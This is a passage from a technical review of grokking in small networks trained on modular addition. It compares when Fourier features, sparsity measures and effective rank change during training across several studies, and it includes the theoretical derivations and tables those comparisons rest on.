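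This order of events is the main evidence that the circuit does not appear suddenly when the network groks. Regressing the logits on the five cosines of the finished algorithm also shows each cosine's coefficient growing smoothly over training. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. It never generalised and its excluded loss did not rise, so continued training after memorisation is not enough to cause the rise.

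The evidence shows that a working version of the circuit exists on the plateau and that the network already depends on it for the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit is formed "well before grokking occurs", which is too strong if it means that the circuit is complete by epoch 9,400. The restricted loss keeps falling through clean-up, and its curve bends where the test loss starts to drop.

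The jump in the Gini coefficients is compatible with this, because they respond weakly to the growth of a few frequencies and strongly to the disappearance of the rest. For 56 frequencies of equal strength, the coefficient is 0. If five of them grow to three times the strength of the others, the coefficient reaches only 0.14. If the other 51 then shrink to a tenth of their size, it rises to 0.66. A network could therefore build most of its circuit with little effect on the coefficient, which would then rise steeply as the other frequencies disappear.

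A phase's share of time in the table is a poor measure of how much changes during it. Circuit formation takes up more than half of the 14,000 epochs, but the 4,600 epochs of clean-up are also long enough for a large change. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about 1% of its size in that time if no gradient updates opposed it. The percentages also depend on the endpoint chosen, since clean-up is 33% of the first 14,000 epochs but under 12% of the full 40,000. The phase boundaries follow bends in the curves rather than a numerical threshold that another researcher could apply to a different run.

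### Other seeds, depths and primes

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main run with four other random seeds. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, and circuit formation and clean-up then followed in the same order but at different times. In each of the four repeats, the restricted loss began to fall before the test loss, and the Gini coefficients rose slowly at first and quickly during clean-up. These networks ended up with three or four key frequencies rather than the main run's five, and the frequencies differed between seeds. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, well above the loss from random guessing.

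The phases are harder to make out in two-layer transformers because slingshots, which are episodes of unstable training, disturb the loss curves. Nanda and colleagues show the excluded loss for one two-layer run, and it too changes fairly smoothly before the network groks. Some two-layer networks ended with much higher test losses (up to 0.065) than the one-layer networks, so they are a less clean test.

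Changing the prime had a large effect on whether generalisation was delayed. Networks trained on P = 109 behaved just like the main network. With P = 53, networks never generalised at the original weight decay but did grok when it was five times stronger. With P = 401 and 30% of the pairs, they generalised immediately at six different strengths of weight decay. The published curves for these primes show training and test losses, so they confirm that grokking is common but give little information about its phases. The evidence for the three-phase timeline comes mainly from five one-layer networks with the same prime, architecture and fraction of training data.

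### Fourier structure during memorisation

He et al. found much more Fourier structure at an earlier stage. They trained their network without attention on 75% of the pairs for P = 23 (about 397 of 529), with a weight decay coefficient of 2. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and about 70% on the test pairs. A network that ignores the order of its inputs would get almost exactly that test accuracy from memorisation, since about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set.

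The network first memorised the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set. Each of these counts twice because the network treats both orders alike. By about step 1,000 it had mastered them, while its accuracy on the training pairs without a mirror image, which it learned last, had dropped to zero.

Over the same period, the average IPR rose significantly, and the phases of each neuron's input and output waves became roughly aligned. All the frequencies within a neuron grew, but at different speeds, so one began to dominate. He et al. call the outcome a "perturbed Fourier solution". The neurons already had recognisable waves, but these were mixed with enough of the other frequencies to fit the training pairs without generalising.

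The test loss then fell sharply as weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron and the dominant one continued to grow. This stage lasted until around step 10,000. After that, the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

Both studies link the sharp fall in test loss to the removal of unwanted frequencies, but they differ on what comes before it. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the network memorises the training data without using the key frequencies, then spends thousands of epochs building a circuit from them. In He and colleagues' run, part of the Fourier structure is in place by the fitting step, and there is no separate phase of circuit formation. If their account holds more widely, some of the change is not "late" even in the weak sense.

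The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. An average IPR per neuron can rise while a Gini coefficient for the whole matrix stays flat, if different neurons favour different frequencies. He and colleagues did not compute restricted or excluded losses, so their results do not show how much the memorising network relied on its waves to answer. The networks also differ in prime, architecture and the share of data used for training. Someone would have to apply all four measures to the same run to settle the matter.

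Step counts are not comparable either, because weight decay shrinks weights at different rates in different experiments. He et al. give a learning rate of 0.0001 for their experiments. At that rate, with a coefficient of 2, weight decay halves a weight that has no opposing gradient in about 3,500 steps, compared with 693 in the runs of Nanda et al. All else being equal, a clean-up that relies on weight decay should take about five times as many steps in He et al.'s experiments.

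### The complexity of the weights

A measure that doesn't depend on frequencies can show whether the weights become simpler in a more general sense. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No method can compute it for every object, so Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, estimated it for the weights of a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic mod 97.

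They sorted each layer's weights by value into four equal-sized groups, replaced every weight with its group's label, and cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks. They looked up a complexity score for each distinct block, derived from how often very small programs produce it. The complexity estimate for a layer counts each distinct block's score once and adds the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor does not change the labels, so weight decay cannot lower the estimate simply by making the weights smaller.

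The paper's introduction describes complexity falling continuously while training and test accuracy are both constant, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. Complexity stays on a high plateau between steps 100 and 1,000, drops steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and reaches its minimum by step 100,000. The Gini coefficient and IPR of the embedding matrix are low during memorisation and rise steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as complexity drops.

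Zhang and colleagues based this analysis on four checkpoints, each ten times as far into training as the one before. They label the checkpoint at step 1,000 "memorisation" and the one at step 10,000 "emergence". Complexity drops between these two checkpoints, which are too far apart to show whether the drop came during the plateau or as test accuracy rose. The results are consistent with hidden progress during the plateau but are weaker evidence for it than the excluded loss.

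Another weakness of the estimate is that it depends on the order in which a network's neurons are listed, which is arbitrary. Reordering them changes the 4 × 4 blocks without changing what the network computes. The estimate will therefore miss some real regularities if the neurons that share them are far apart in the matrix.

### Training without a delay

Fourier features can form without a late phase. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without a delay, yet ended up with the same algorithm as those that had grokked. The table compares one run at each share of the data. Its last column shows how much of the variance in the logits a sum of cosines at the key frequencies explains.

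| Share of pairs | Delay | Key frequencies | Gini, neuron-logit map | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 4 | 0.79 | 94.9% |
| 50% | Yes | 5 | 0.77 | 91.2% |
| 60% | No | 4 | 0.84 | 96.4% |
| 70% | No | 3 | 0.91 | 99.0% |
| 80% | No | 2 | 0.80 | 63.9% |
| 90% | No | 4 | 0.88 | 98.6% |

The four networks without a delay are at least as sparse as the two that grokked, and the cosines fit the logits better in three of them. The exception is the run at 80%, whose two listed frequencies leave more than a third of the variance unexplained. That run still reached a very low test loss, so the list may be missing a frequency that the network uses.

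The networks that He and colleagues trained on the whole addition table also developed nearly pure waves in their neurons, so a network can form such waves without first memorising an incomplete table and then discarding what it memorised.

Like more data, smaller initial weights can remove the delay. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on a fixed 70% of the pairs for P = 113, multiplying all the initial weights by a factor that varied between runs. Larger factors favour memorisation and lengthen the delay. The researchers counted a run as grokking if generalising took more than twice as long as fitting the training pairs, with each time measured to the point where accuracy came within 5% of its maximum. Runs met this criterion at factors above about 0.4.

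This design makes the comparison fairer because both groups have the same architecture, data and weight decay. In both, each neuron responded mainly to the sine and cosine of one frequency. The mean IPR was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the steadily trained ones. Manning-Coe and colleagues expected about 1/2 for a neuron that divides its strength between one sine and one cosine. They conclude that the two groups learned the same features.

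The grokked networks were slightly less concentrated, which if anything counts against the idea that a late phase makes features clean. They may have had less time to develop clean features, because all runs stopped after 1,000 epochs and the grokked networks had spent more of those epochs on the plateau.

The timing within these runs is more informative than the final values. In the grokking runs, the IPR rose throughout the plateau while accuracy and loss did not improve, which agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found in transformers. But in both the grokking and non-grokking runs, it kept rising well after accuracy and loss had levelled off, so some late sharpening of the waves seems to be normal when training on this task, whether or not the network groks.

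The networks became simpler in different respects at different times. Manning-Coe and colleagues set growing fractions of the smallest weights to zero and measured how well accuracy held up. Networks tolerated this best shortly after they had generalised. Their compressibility index peaked at 67% above its eventual level in the grokking runs and 50% above it in the steady runs. It then declined while the IPR continued to rise, so the networks were easiest to prune before their neurons came closest to pure waves. Zhang and colleagues found that complexity and Fourier sparsity changed over the same interval, but their checkpoints were too far apart to detect such a difference in timing.

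Loss can also fall abruptly without a delay between training and test performance. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new examples at every step. Training and test loss coincided because sums almost never repeated, but the loss fell in several abrupt drops as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. When they limited training to 700 fixed examples, there was a long gap between training and test performance. They saw the same contrast on two other tasks, copying repeated sequences and picking out a marked symbol, when they limited training to 512 examples.

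These runs show that Fourier features can form while the network is fitting its data. The long delay in grokking therefore results from limited data or large initial weights; the features do not require it. Even without this delay, sparsity keeps increasing after the network has fitted its data. Grokking adds a period when the network fits its examples by other means, leaving a memorised component that must be removed before test performance can recover.

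The table below shows when most of the change in each measure occurs. If the published curves do not show how the change is divided between two periods, the table lists both.

| Measure | Study | When most of the change occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss, rise | Nanda and colleagues | Circuit formation |
| Restricted loss, fall | Nanda and colleagues | Circuit formation and clean-up; the split depends on the scale |
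| Gini coefficients of the embedding and neuron-logit map | Nanda and colleagues | Clean-up |
| Mean IPR per neuron, P = 23 | He and colleagues | Memorisation and the pruning that accompanies the fall in test loss |
| Mean IPR per neuron, P = 113 | Manning-Coe and colleagues | Spread over the plateau and the period after generalisation |
| Gini coefficient and IPR of the embedding, 48 layers | Zhang and colleagues | Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 |
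| Estimated Kolmogorov complexity, 48 layers | Zhang and colleagues | Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 |

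## How each neuron settles on one frequency

A neuron with random initial weights responds to every frequency, but by the end of training nearly all of its strength lies at one. According to He and colleagues, the frequencies compete inside each neuron, and small differences in the initial weights decide which one wins. Their proofs for modular addition, like those in the two other theories described below, apply to networks with one hidden layer and no attention, so they do not cover the transformers in earlier sections.

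### Magnitude, phase and misalignment

A neuron in these networks has one input weight for each number x, which it uses for both a and b, and one output weight for each answer c. Any such list is a sum of waves, so He and colleagues write

input weight for x = sum over k of αₖ cos(2πkx/P + φₖ)

output weight for c = sum over k of βₖ cos(2πkc/P + ψₖ)

Here αₖ and βₖ are the magnitudes, and φₖ and ψₖ are the phases. Each sum also has a constant term, which hardly changes early in training.

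For a single frequency, dropping the subscripts, the misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. The factor of two comes from squaring, which He and colleagues use in place of ReLU in their theory. Squaring the sum of the neuron's waves in a and b gives a result that includes the wave α² cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), where w = 2πk/P. The output weight for the right answer, c = a + b, is β cos(w(a + b) + ψ). The product of the two, averaged over all pairs, is ½α²β cos D, which is the average amount the frequency adds to the right answer's score.

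Early in training, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that raises this amount fastest. In the limit of very small steps, this gives

rate of change of α = 2Pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = Pα² cos D

rate of change of D = −P(4β + α²/β) sin D

He et al. print the last equation with a minus sign inside the brackets, but their separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus sign.

The cosine determines how fast both magnitudes grow. They grow faster the closer D is to zero, and they shrink if D is more than 90° from zero. The sine rotates the two phases until D reaches zero, and the phases rotate faster when the magnitudes are larger.

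The equations also keep α²β sin D constant, so the weights must grow for the phases to align closely, but not by much. If α and β start equal and D starts at 90°, D falls below 6° by the time β has grown by a factor of 1.8. A neuron that starts with tiny weights therefore aligns its phases while those weights are still tiny.

### How a small lead becomes dominance

Suppose a neuron has two frequencies, A and B, that are already aligned, and that each has an input magnitude √2 times its output magnitude. The equations preserve this ratio and reduce to

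rate of change of β = 2Pβ²

The solution is β(t) = β(0)/(1 − 2Pβ(0)t). In the table, A starts at 1 and B at 1.1, in units of A's initial magnitude, and time is in units of 1/(2Pβ(0)), with β(0) taken from A. The last column gives the inverse participation ratio (IPR), computed with one strength per frequency.

| Time | A | B | B divided by A | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
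| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 | 0.98 |

A frequency's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so B's initial 10% lead widens slowly at first and then very fast. If both frequencies grew exponentially at the same rate, the lead would stay at 10%. In the formula, B becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9. The formula stops describing real weights before then, because the equations hold only while the logits are small.

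A frequency also grows more slowly when its phase is poorly aligned. Suppose two frequencies start with equal magnitudes, one aligned and the other 60° out of alignment. According to the full equations, when the aligned frequency has grown twentyfold, it is about three times as large as the other, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it is about 11 times as large.

He and colleagues proved a general version of this for a neuron whose frequencies all start with the same magnitude. With high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate, in a time that scales roughly as log P divided by P times the initial magnitude. They also varied both starting conditions in simulations and found that larger initial magnitudes and smaller misalignments gave larger magnitudes after 10,000 steps. They call the process a lottery ticket mechanism, where a frequency's ticket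 is its initial magnitudes and misalignment.

### Which results survive outside the theory

The derivation relies on three main assumptions. Small initial weights keep the predictions close to uniform, so each neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights. Squaring makes each frequency's contribution exactly proportional to α²β cos D. Training on all pairs makes every product that mixes different frequencies average to zero, so the frequencies grow independently. The equations also leave out weight decay.

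The pattern holds approximately with ReLU. He and colleagues gave each neuron a single frequency at the start and trained the network with ReLU. The neurons kept their main frequencies and aligned their phases, but small waves appeared at three and five times the main frequency in the input weights and at two and three times in the output weights. The researchers showed that the push towards the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r². In experiments, ReLU networks that started from ordinary random weights also ended with one frequency per neuron, but the theorem about the winning frequency does not cover this case.

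In practice, squaring works worse than ReLU. The acceleration that makes one frequency dominate within a neuron also operates between neurons, so the neurons with the best initial alignment outgrow the rest and dominate the output, which makes training unstable.

When part of the data is held out for testing, products of different frequencies no longer cancel exactly. The perturbed waves that He and colleagues found in their grokking run look like the result of the same competition with added noise. But no one has proved that the frequency with the best start is the one left after weight decay prunes the others.

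### Tian's three stages

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) asks how the hidden neurons receive any useful training signal. His network has separate input weights for a and b and minimises squared error.

In the first stage, lazy learning, the output weights fit the training answers by combining the hidden neurons' random responses, while the hidden weights barely move. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) had already proposed that grokking is a delayed move from this regime to feature learning. According to Tian, the move starts because weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small to fit the data perfectly, and the remaining error produces a gradient for the hidden neurons. When the weight decay coefficient is small, this gradient is proportional to it.

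In the second stage, independent feature learning, the gradient for each neuron depends only on that neuron's activations. The neuron climbs an energy function:

E = ½ × sum over answers of (total centred activation on training pairs with that answer)²

"Centred" means after subtracting the neuron's average activation. The energy is high if the neuron's activation differs systematically from one answer to another. Tian proved that for a squaring network trained on all pairs with an odd P, every local maximum of the energy is a single frequency. These maxima all have the same energy, which is P/16 for weights of unit length. No frequency has a built-in advantage, so the maximum a neuron reaches depends on its initial weights. This fits He and colleagues' account.

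Under Tian's theory, the single-frequency maxima also persist, with high probability, when some pairs are held out, provided the number of randomly chosen training pairs is at least of order P log P. The required share of the table therefore shrinks roughly as (log P)/P. In his experiments, the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this curve. The theory does not fix the constant, so it cannot be used to predict whether 30% is enough for a given prime. But the predicted trend matches the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which generalised more readily with larger primes.

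Near the boundary, the outcome depends on the learning rate as well as the initial weights. Tian trained networks on 20% of the pairs for P = 127. Networks trained with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 reached single-frequency solutions, but those trained with 0.005 reached solutions that had much higher energy and did not generalise. When data is scarce, a large step can carry a neuron away from the frequency it was approaching.

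The neurons start to affect one another in the third stage, interactive feature learning. If they have learned only some of the frequencies, the remaining error comes from the missing ones. Tian proved for squaring networks that the energy function then has local maxima only at those missing frequencies. A neuron that has not yet settled on a frequency can therefore end up at a different one from the one its initial weights favoured.

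Tian and He et al. disagree about when Fourier structure first appears. In Tian's three-stage account, the network fits its training data with random features and learns useful ones later, but He et al. found partly formed waves by the end of memorisation. Tian's equations allow for this, because small initial output weights let a useful gradient reach the hidden layer at the start of training. The theory does not predict how long the transitions between stages take.

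### Dormant neurons that activate in turn

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training from very small initial weights as a process in which neurons become active one after another. A dormant neuron has weights so small that it contributes almost nothing to the output. Its weights change direction much faster than they grow, turning to increase the neuron's utility, which is the average match between its output and the error left by the active neurons. The first neuron to reach a threshold size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together to reduce the loss, which changes the error that the dormant ones respond to.

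For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues trained a squaring network on all pairs, with each number encoded as a shifted copy of a list that can be chosen freely. A neuron's utility is highest when all its weights are waves at the strongest frequency in that list and their phases are aligned. If a and b share input weights and the list is the usual single 1 among zeros, this alignment condition is the same as He and colleagues' condition D = 0.

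To analyse what follows, Kunin and colleagues assume that a group of neurons with the same frequency activates together. Six or more such neurons can fit that frequency completely, which removes it from the error. The remaining dormant neurons then turn towards the next strongest frequency. Tian found much the same effect in the interactive stage.

The theory predicts the order in which a network learns its frequencies. Kunin and colleagues built a list for P = 20 from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned them in that order, and the loss dropped each time. Their lower bound on the waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of a frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times as long, all else being equal.

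In the standard task, however, the input list contains every frequency in equal amounts, so the ordering rule favours none of them and the neurons' random initial weights determine the choice. The theory also leaves out weight decay and held-out pairs, so it explains how frequencies can appear one by one but not why generalisation is delayed. Kunin and colleagues proved that their approximation matches gradient descent as the initial weights approach zero, but only for a simpler linear network. For modular addition, the evidence comes from simulations.

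### A test of the repulsion theorem

Tian also proved that neurons with similar activations repel each other in the interactive stage. This comes from the inverse of a matrix that records how much the activations of each pair of neurons overlap. For two neurons, the matrix has rows (s, c) and (c, s), where c is their overlap, and the off-diagonal entry of its inverse is −c/(s² − c²). If c is positive, this entry is negative and adds a term to each neuron's gradient that pushes it away from the other. With more neurons, the same rule applies to the overlap that remains between two neurons after accounting for all the others.

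Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested this on Tian's setup, with P = 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the input pairs used for training. At several checkpoints, he took the 200 pairs of neurons with the most similar activations and compared the two signs. To look for a trace of repulsion in the weight updates, he also put the last 20 updates to the hidden weights in a matrix and divided its second-largest squared singular value by its third-largest. A high ratio means the updates lie mainly along two directions.

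| Measurement | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that follow the sign rule | 86.5% at epoch 50, 98.5% at epoch 300 (medians of 5 seeds) | 91% at epoch 100, 100% at epoch 500 (1 seed) |
| Grokking runs in which the detector found the two-direction pattern | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Late ratio, compared with runs without weight decay | 229 times as high | 1.4 times as high |

Xu concludes that repulsion holds across activation functions but shows up in the updates only with squaring. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the sign rule is an algebraic fact about inverse matrices and so holds for any activations, including those of an untrained network. Agreement with the rule below 100% must therefore come from errors in the calculation, and its rise over training does not show that repulsion is starting.

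The rule also gives the direction of the push but not its strength. In the squaring networks, repulsion did not stop the most similar neurons from becoming more alike, and the median similarity of the 200 most similar pairs rose from 0.20 at epoch 50 to 0.64 at epoch 300.

The difference in the updates is an empirical result. With ReLU, one direction dominated them. Xu connects this to a theorem of Tian's about how different activation functions memorise, but this explanation is a conjecture because the theorem assumes all the training pairs have the same answer. The detector's results also depend on the number of updates in its window. With windows of five or ten updates, it gave false alarms in all three control runs, which had no weight decay and did not grok.

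The two-direction pattern also appears too late to explain generalisation. With squaring, test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102, while the detector responded at epoch 174, a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%.

### Why the proofs do not carry over to transformers

The growth equations, the energy function's single-frequency maxima and the order of activation are all results about networks that sum the contributions of a single hidden layer. Tian sketches an extension to more layers, but without attention. Kunin and colleagues analyse a transformer with attention and no nonlinear activation, but they train it on linear regression.

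Nanda and colleagues' trained transformer uses only five of the 56 frequencies. If each of its 512 neurons had settled on a frequency independently, with all 56 equally likely, about nine neurons would have settled on each, and probably none would have been left out. Competition inside separate neurons cannot explain this on its own, so something must coordinate which frequencies they settle on. The trained embedding is a plausible candidate, because every neuron receives the numbers through it. This would fit the effect of trainable embeddings that McCracken and colleagues observed.

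### Is the winning frequency fixed early?

Under He and colleagues' assumptions, the initial weights determine which frequency wins. In the worked example, B is bound to win from time 0, but its lead grows slowly at first. More than halfway to the point where the formula breaks down, the lead has grown only from 10% to 22%, and the IPR has barely changed. Most of the visible change comes in a short burst near the end. The IPR can therefore rise late even when the winning frequency was determined at the start.

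The other two theories restrict this conclusion to neurons that grow early. In Kunin and colleagues' account, a neuron that stays dormant while others learn its favoured frequency will turn towards another one. Tian's interactive stage similarly redirects neurons that have not yet settled on a frequency. Their final frequency therefore depends on what the rest of the network learns during training.

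Tian's theory also predicts that the wait before feature learning is inversely proportional to weight decay. Xu's squaring networks reached 50% test accuracy at epoch 1,094 with a weight decay of 0.00001 (one seed), and at medians of 312 with 0.00005 and 174 with 0.0001. The wait shortened as weight decay increased, but by less than the theory predicts, and it did not shorten at all between 0.0002 and 0.0005. Weak weight decay can thus delay the growth of a frequency by hundreds of epochs, even if the initial weights have already determined which frequency will grow.

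## When singular values concentrate

Fourier measures only work when researchers know which frequencies to look for. Those frequencies are known for modular addition, but tasks such as matching brackets or translating commands have no obvious list of them. Researchers can compute singular values without such a list, so several have used them to find when grokking networks change internally. Their estimates range from shortly before the grokking step to long after it, partly because the networks differ and partly because the researchers took singular values of different things: the weights, the path the weights follow during training, and the network's activations.

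### Effective rank and spectral gaps

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Trained weights rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use a softer count. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute

spectral entropy: H = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

effective rank = e^H

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) uses Roy and Vetterli's (2007) definition of effective rank, which equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

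Many small singular values can greatly raise the effective rank. The table shows a matrix with 113 singular values, ten of which belong to a circuit.

| Ten circuit values | Other 103 values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 113 |
| 3 | 1 | 104 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 12.5 |

When the circuit triples in strength, the effective rank falls by only 9. Nearly all of the fall comes when the other singular values shrink, so a late fall in effective rank is not evidence that the circuit's directions formed late. The Gini coefficient has the same bias.

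A spectral gap is the difference between two successive singular values, such as σ₁ − σ₂ for the largest two. It shows whether one direction dominates. Unlike the effective rank, it depends on the overall size of the weights. Halving every weight halves every gap without changing how concentrated the singular values are. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ stays the same when the weights are rescaled.

### Two directions for each frequency

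The Fourier algorithm leads to a definite prediction about the neuron-logit map. Suppose neuron j writes a wave of one key frequency to the logits, with magnitude βⱼ and phase ψⱼ. Its column in the map is

βⱼ cos(wc + ψⱼ) = βⱼ cos ψⱼ × cos(wc) − βⱼ sin ψⱼ × sin(wc)

The columns of neurons that share a frequency are all mixtures of the same two patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc), so each frequency adds two to the rank however many neurons share it. Five key frequencies therefore give rank 10, which matches the rank of about 10 that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network.

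The sizes of the singular values depend on how the neurons' phases are spread. Over the 113 answers, the sine and cosine patterns are orthogonal (perpendicular) and equally long, and patterns of different frequencies are orthogonal too. For the neurons at one frequency, let S be the sum of βⱼ². Mark a point at angle 2ψⱼ on the unit circle for each neuron, average the points with weights βⱼ², and let r be the distance of this average from the centre. If every neuron has only one frequency, the two singular values are

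½√(PS(1 + r)) and ½√(PS(1 − r))

The two singular values are equal when r = 0, which happens when the vectors of cosine coefficients βⱼ cos ψⱼ and sine coefficients βⱼ sin ψⱼ are orthogonal and have equal norms. An even spread of phases, like the one He and colleagues found, meets both conditions, and a random spread comes close. Nanda and colleagues found 44 neurons at frequency 14. With that many neurons of equal magnitude, random phases typically give an r of about 0.15, which makes the larger singular value about 16% larger than the smaller.

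A network with five key frequencies should therefore have five pairs of singular values in its neuron-logit map, with nearly equal values within each pair and a sharp drop after the tenth value. If one frequency is clearly the strongest, σ₁ and σ₂ both belong to it and should be close. A single dominant singular value in this map is not a sign of this circuit, because it would require r close to 1, meaning that all the neurons at the strongest frequency write nearly the same wave or its negative. That frequency could then not be used to distinguish an answer from its mirror image on the circle.

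The effective rank can be somewhat below 10 even in a perfect circuit. If the five pairs have strengths in the proportions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 8.9.

The low-rank prediction also depends on the network using few frequencies. With P = 97, a map that uses all 48 frequencies has rank 96 out of a possible 97, even if every neuron is a pure wave.

### Rank and the fall in test loss

The broadest claim about timing comes from Yunis and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They found that held-out loss falls as all the weight matrices of a grokking transformer become low-rank together. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), revisits the result and describes a stark transition to low rank in averages over three runs on modular addition.

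The thesis also reports similar trends in larger image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models. Ordinary training has no long plateau between fitting the training data and generalising, so these experiments can show that falling rank is common, but not whether rank falls before or after a delayed jump in test accuracy.

In the data-poor runs, networks without enough weight decay neither grokked nor became low-rank within the training budget. With more data, however, the weights of transformers learning modular addition became low-rank from the start of training even without weight decay. Yunis also describes an alignment between neighbouring layers, in which the main output directions of one matrix line up with the main input directions of the next. This alignment begins early in training, before test loss falls.

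Averaging over runs that grok at different steps can hide a short lag, so Mehendale and Chopra looked for one by aligning each run at its own grokking step, when test accuracy reached 95%. They trained one-layer transformers like that of Nanda and colleagues on 30% of the pairs for P = 97 and saved the weights every 250 steps. All the networks had fitted their training data by step 250, but the 29 that grokked did so between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

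The effective rank of the hidden neurons' input weights fell most steeply about 900 steps after the grokking step, however late that step was. In 28 of the 29 networks, the fall began after test accuracy had risen. This result is compatible with what Yunis and colleagues observed, because a lag of 900 steps would be hard to see on a plot of the whole run. It is also good evidence that the fall is late in the strong sense, since it comes thousands of steps after the fitting step and soon after the grokking step.

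In total, the effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in seven that memorised without grokking, so some loss of rank can occur without generalisation. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, so the larger fall in the networks that grokked could be due to grokking, stronger weight decay or both.

### How many directions the network needs

A network whose weights have low effective rank may still need their weaker directions. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether it does by keeping only the strongest directions of one matrix at a time and measuring how much the outputs changed. They tested the embedding matrix, the hidden neurons' input and output weights, and the final matrix that produces the logits.

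Before test accuracy rose, each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. Afterwards, 8 to 13 were enough. At two directions per frequency, this would correspond to four to six frequencies, close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found in their repeated runs.

The number of directions needed fell while test accuracy was rising, somewhat before effective rank fell most steeply. The tail of small singular values can explain the difference in timing. Weak directions may already affect the outputs too little to matter, yet still be numerous enough to keep the effective rank high.

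Truncating a matrix until accuracy drops, as many researchers would, can make a network appear to have become much simpler even when its outputs still depend on nearly every direction. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so as the right answer's lead grows, more directions can be removed without changing any prediction. Mehendale and Chopra demonstrated this with a network that had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, squaring in place of ReLU, and squared error as its loss. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of its test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65, but keeping the outputs within 10% still required at least 122 of 128.

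The network's input weights hardly compressed during training. Their effective rank was 114.6 at the random start, about 116 at the grokking step, and 104 at step 100,000. The network still generalised perfectly, so grokking does not require low-rank weights. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency. This probably kept the rank high, because the weights had no small set of directions to concentrate on.

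The small late fall in this network's effective rank also had an unusual cause. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value roughly doubled, while the smallest 63 of the 128 kept their size. Effective rank can fall because the largest values grow or because the smallest shrink, but only the shrinking resembles a clean-up. Stronger weight decay held back the growth of the leading directions, which reduced the fall from 14.9% without any decay to 0.5% with a coefficient of 0.1. Changing only the constant that Adam adds to avoid division by zero could remove the fall or make it larger.

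### Rank that keeps falling after grokking

The lag can be much longer than 900 steps. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), a single-author preprint, disputes that low rank and generalisation coincide. In attention-free networks trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank of the embedding was three to five times its final value at the grokking step and kept falling for more than 10,000 steps afterwards. In transformers trained until the rank had settled, the rank at the grokking step was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

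A single measurement of effective rank at the grokking step can therefore be misleading. In one series of runs, Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at a different level in each run. Two runs at neighbouring levels had embeddings with nearly the same effective rank at the grokking step, about 46 and 48. The first had only partly generalised and ended at about 42, while the second ended at about 12.

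To find out what controls the lag, Truong compared transformers with and without layer normalisation, which rescales each vector inside the network to a standard size. The results below show what share of the embedding's total loss of rank had occurred by the grokking step.

| Network | Share complete by the grokking step |
|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 87% |
| Network without attention | 66% |
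| Transformer with layer normalisation | 25% |

If these figures hold generally, one design choice can determine whether most of the compression happens before or after the grokking step. This choice may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

The 87% still seems to conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's finding that compression follows grokking, since their transformers also had no layer normalisation, but the two results concern different matrices. Truong measured the embedding, which may compress before the neurons' input weights that Mehendale and Chopra tracked. Truong also cites an experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues in which, under weak weight decay, the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the first layer's rank fell. These results suggest that the matrices in a network don't always become low-rank together.

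Even a fall that is complete by the grokking step can belong to the clean-up phase. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, clean-up began before the network grokked, so some of the 87% could be part of it.

The rank at the end of a run may not be final. In some of Truong's runs, the rank settled after grokking, then fell again much later as the overall size of the weights roughly doubled. Saying that most of the compression has happened by a given step therefore assumes that the rank would not fall further if training continued.

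### One dominant value in the query matrices

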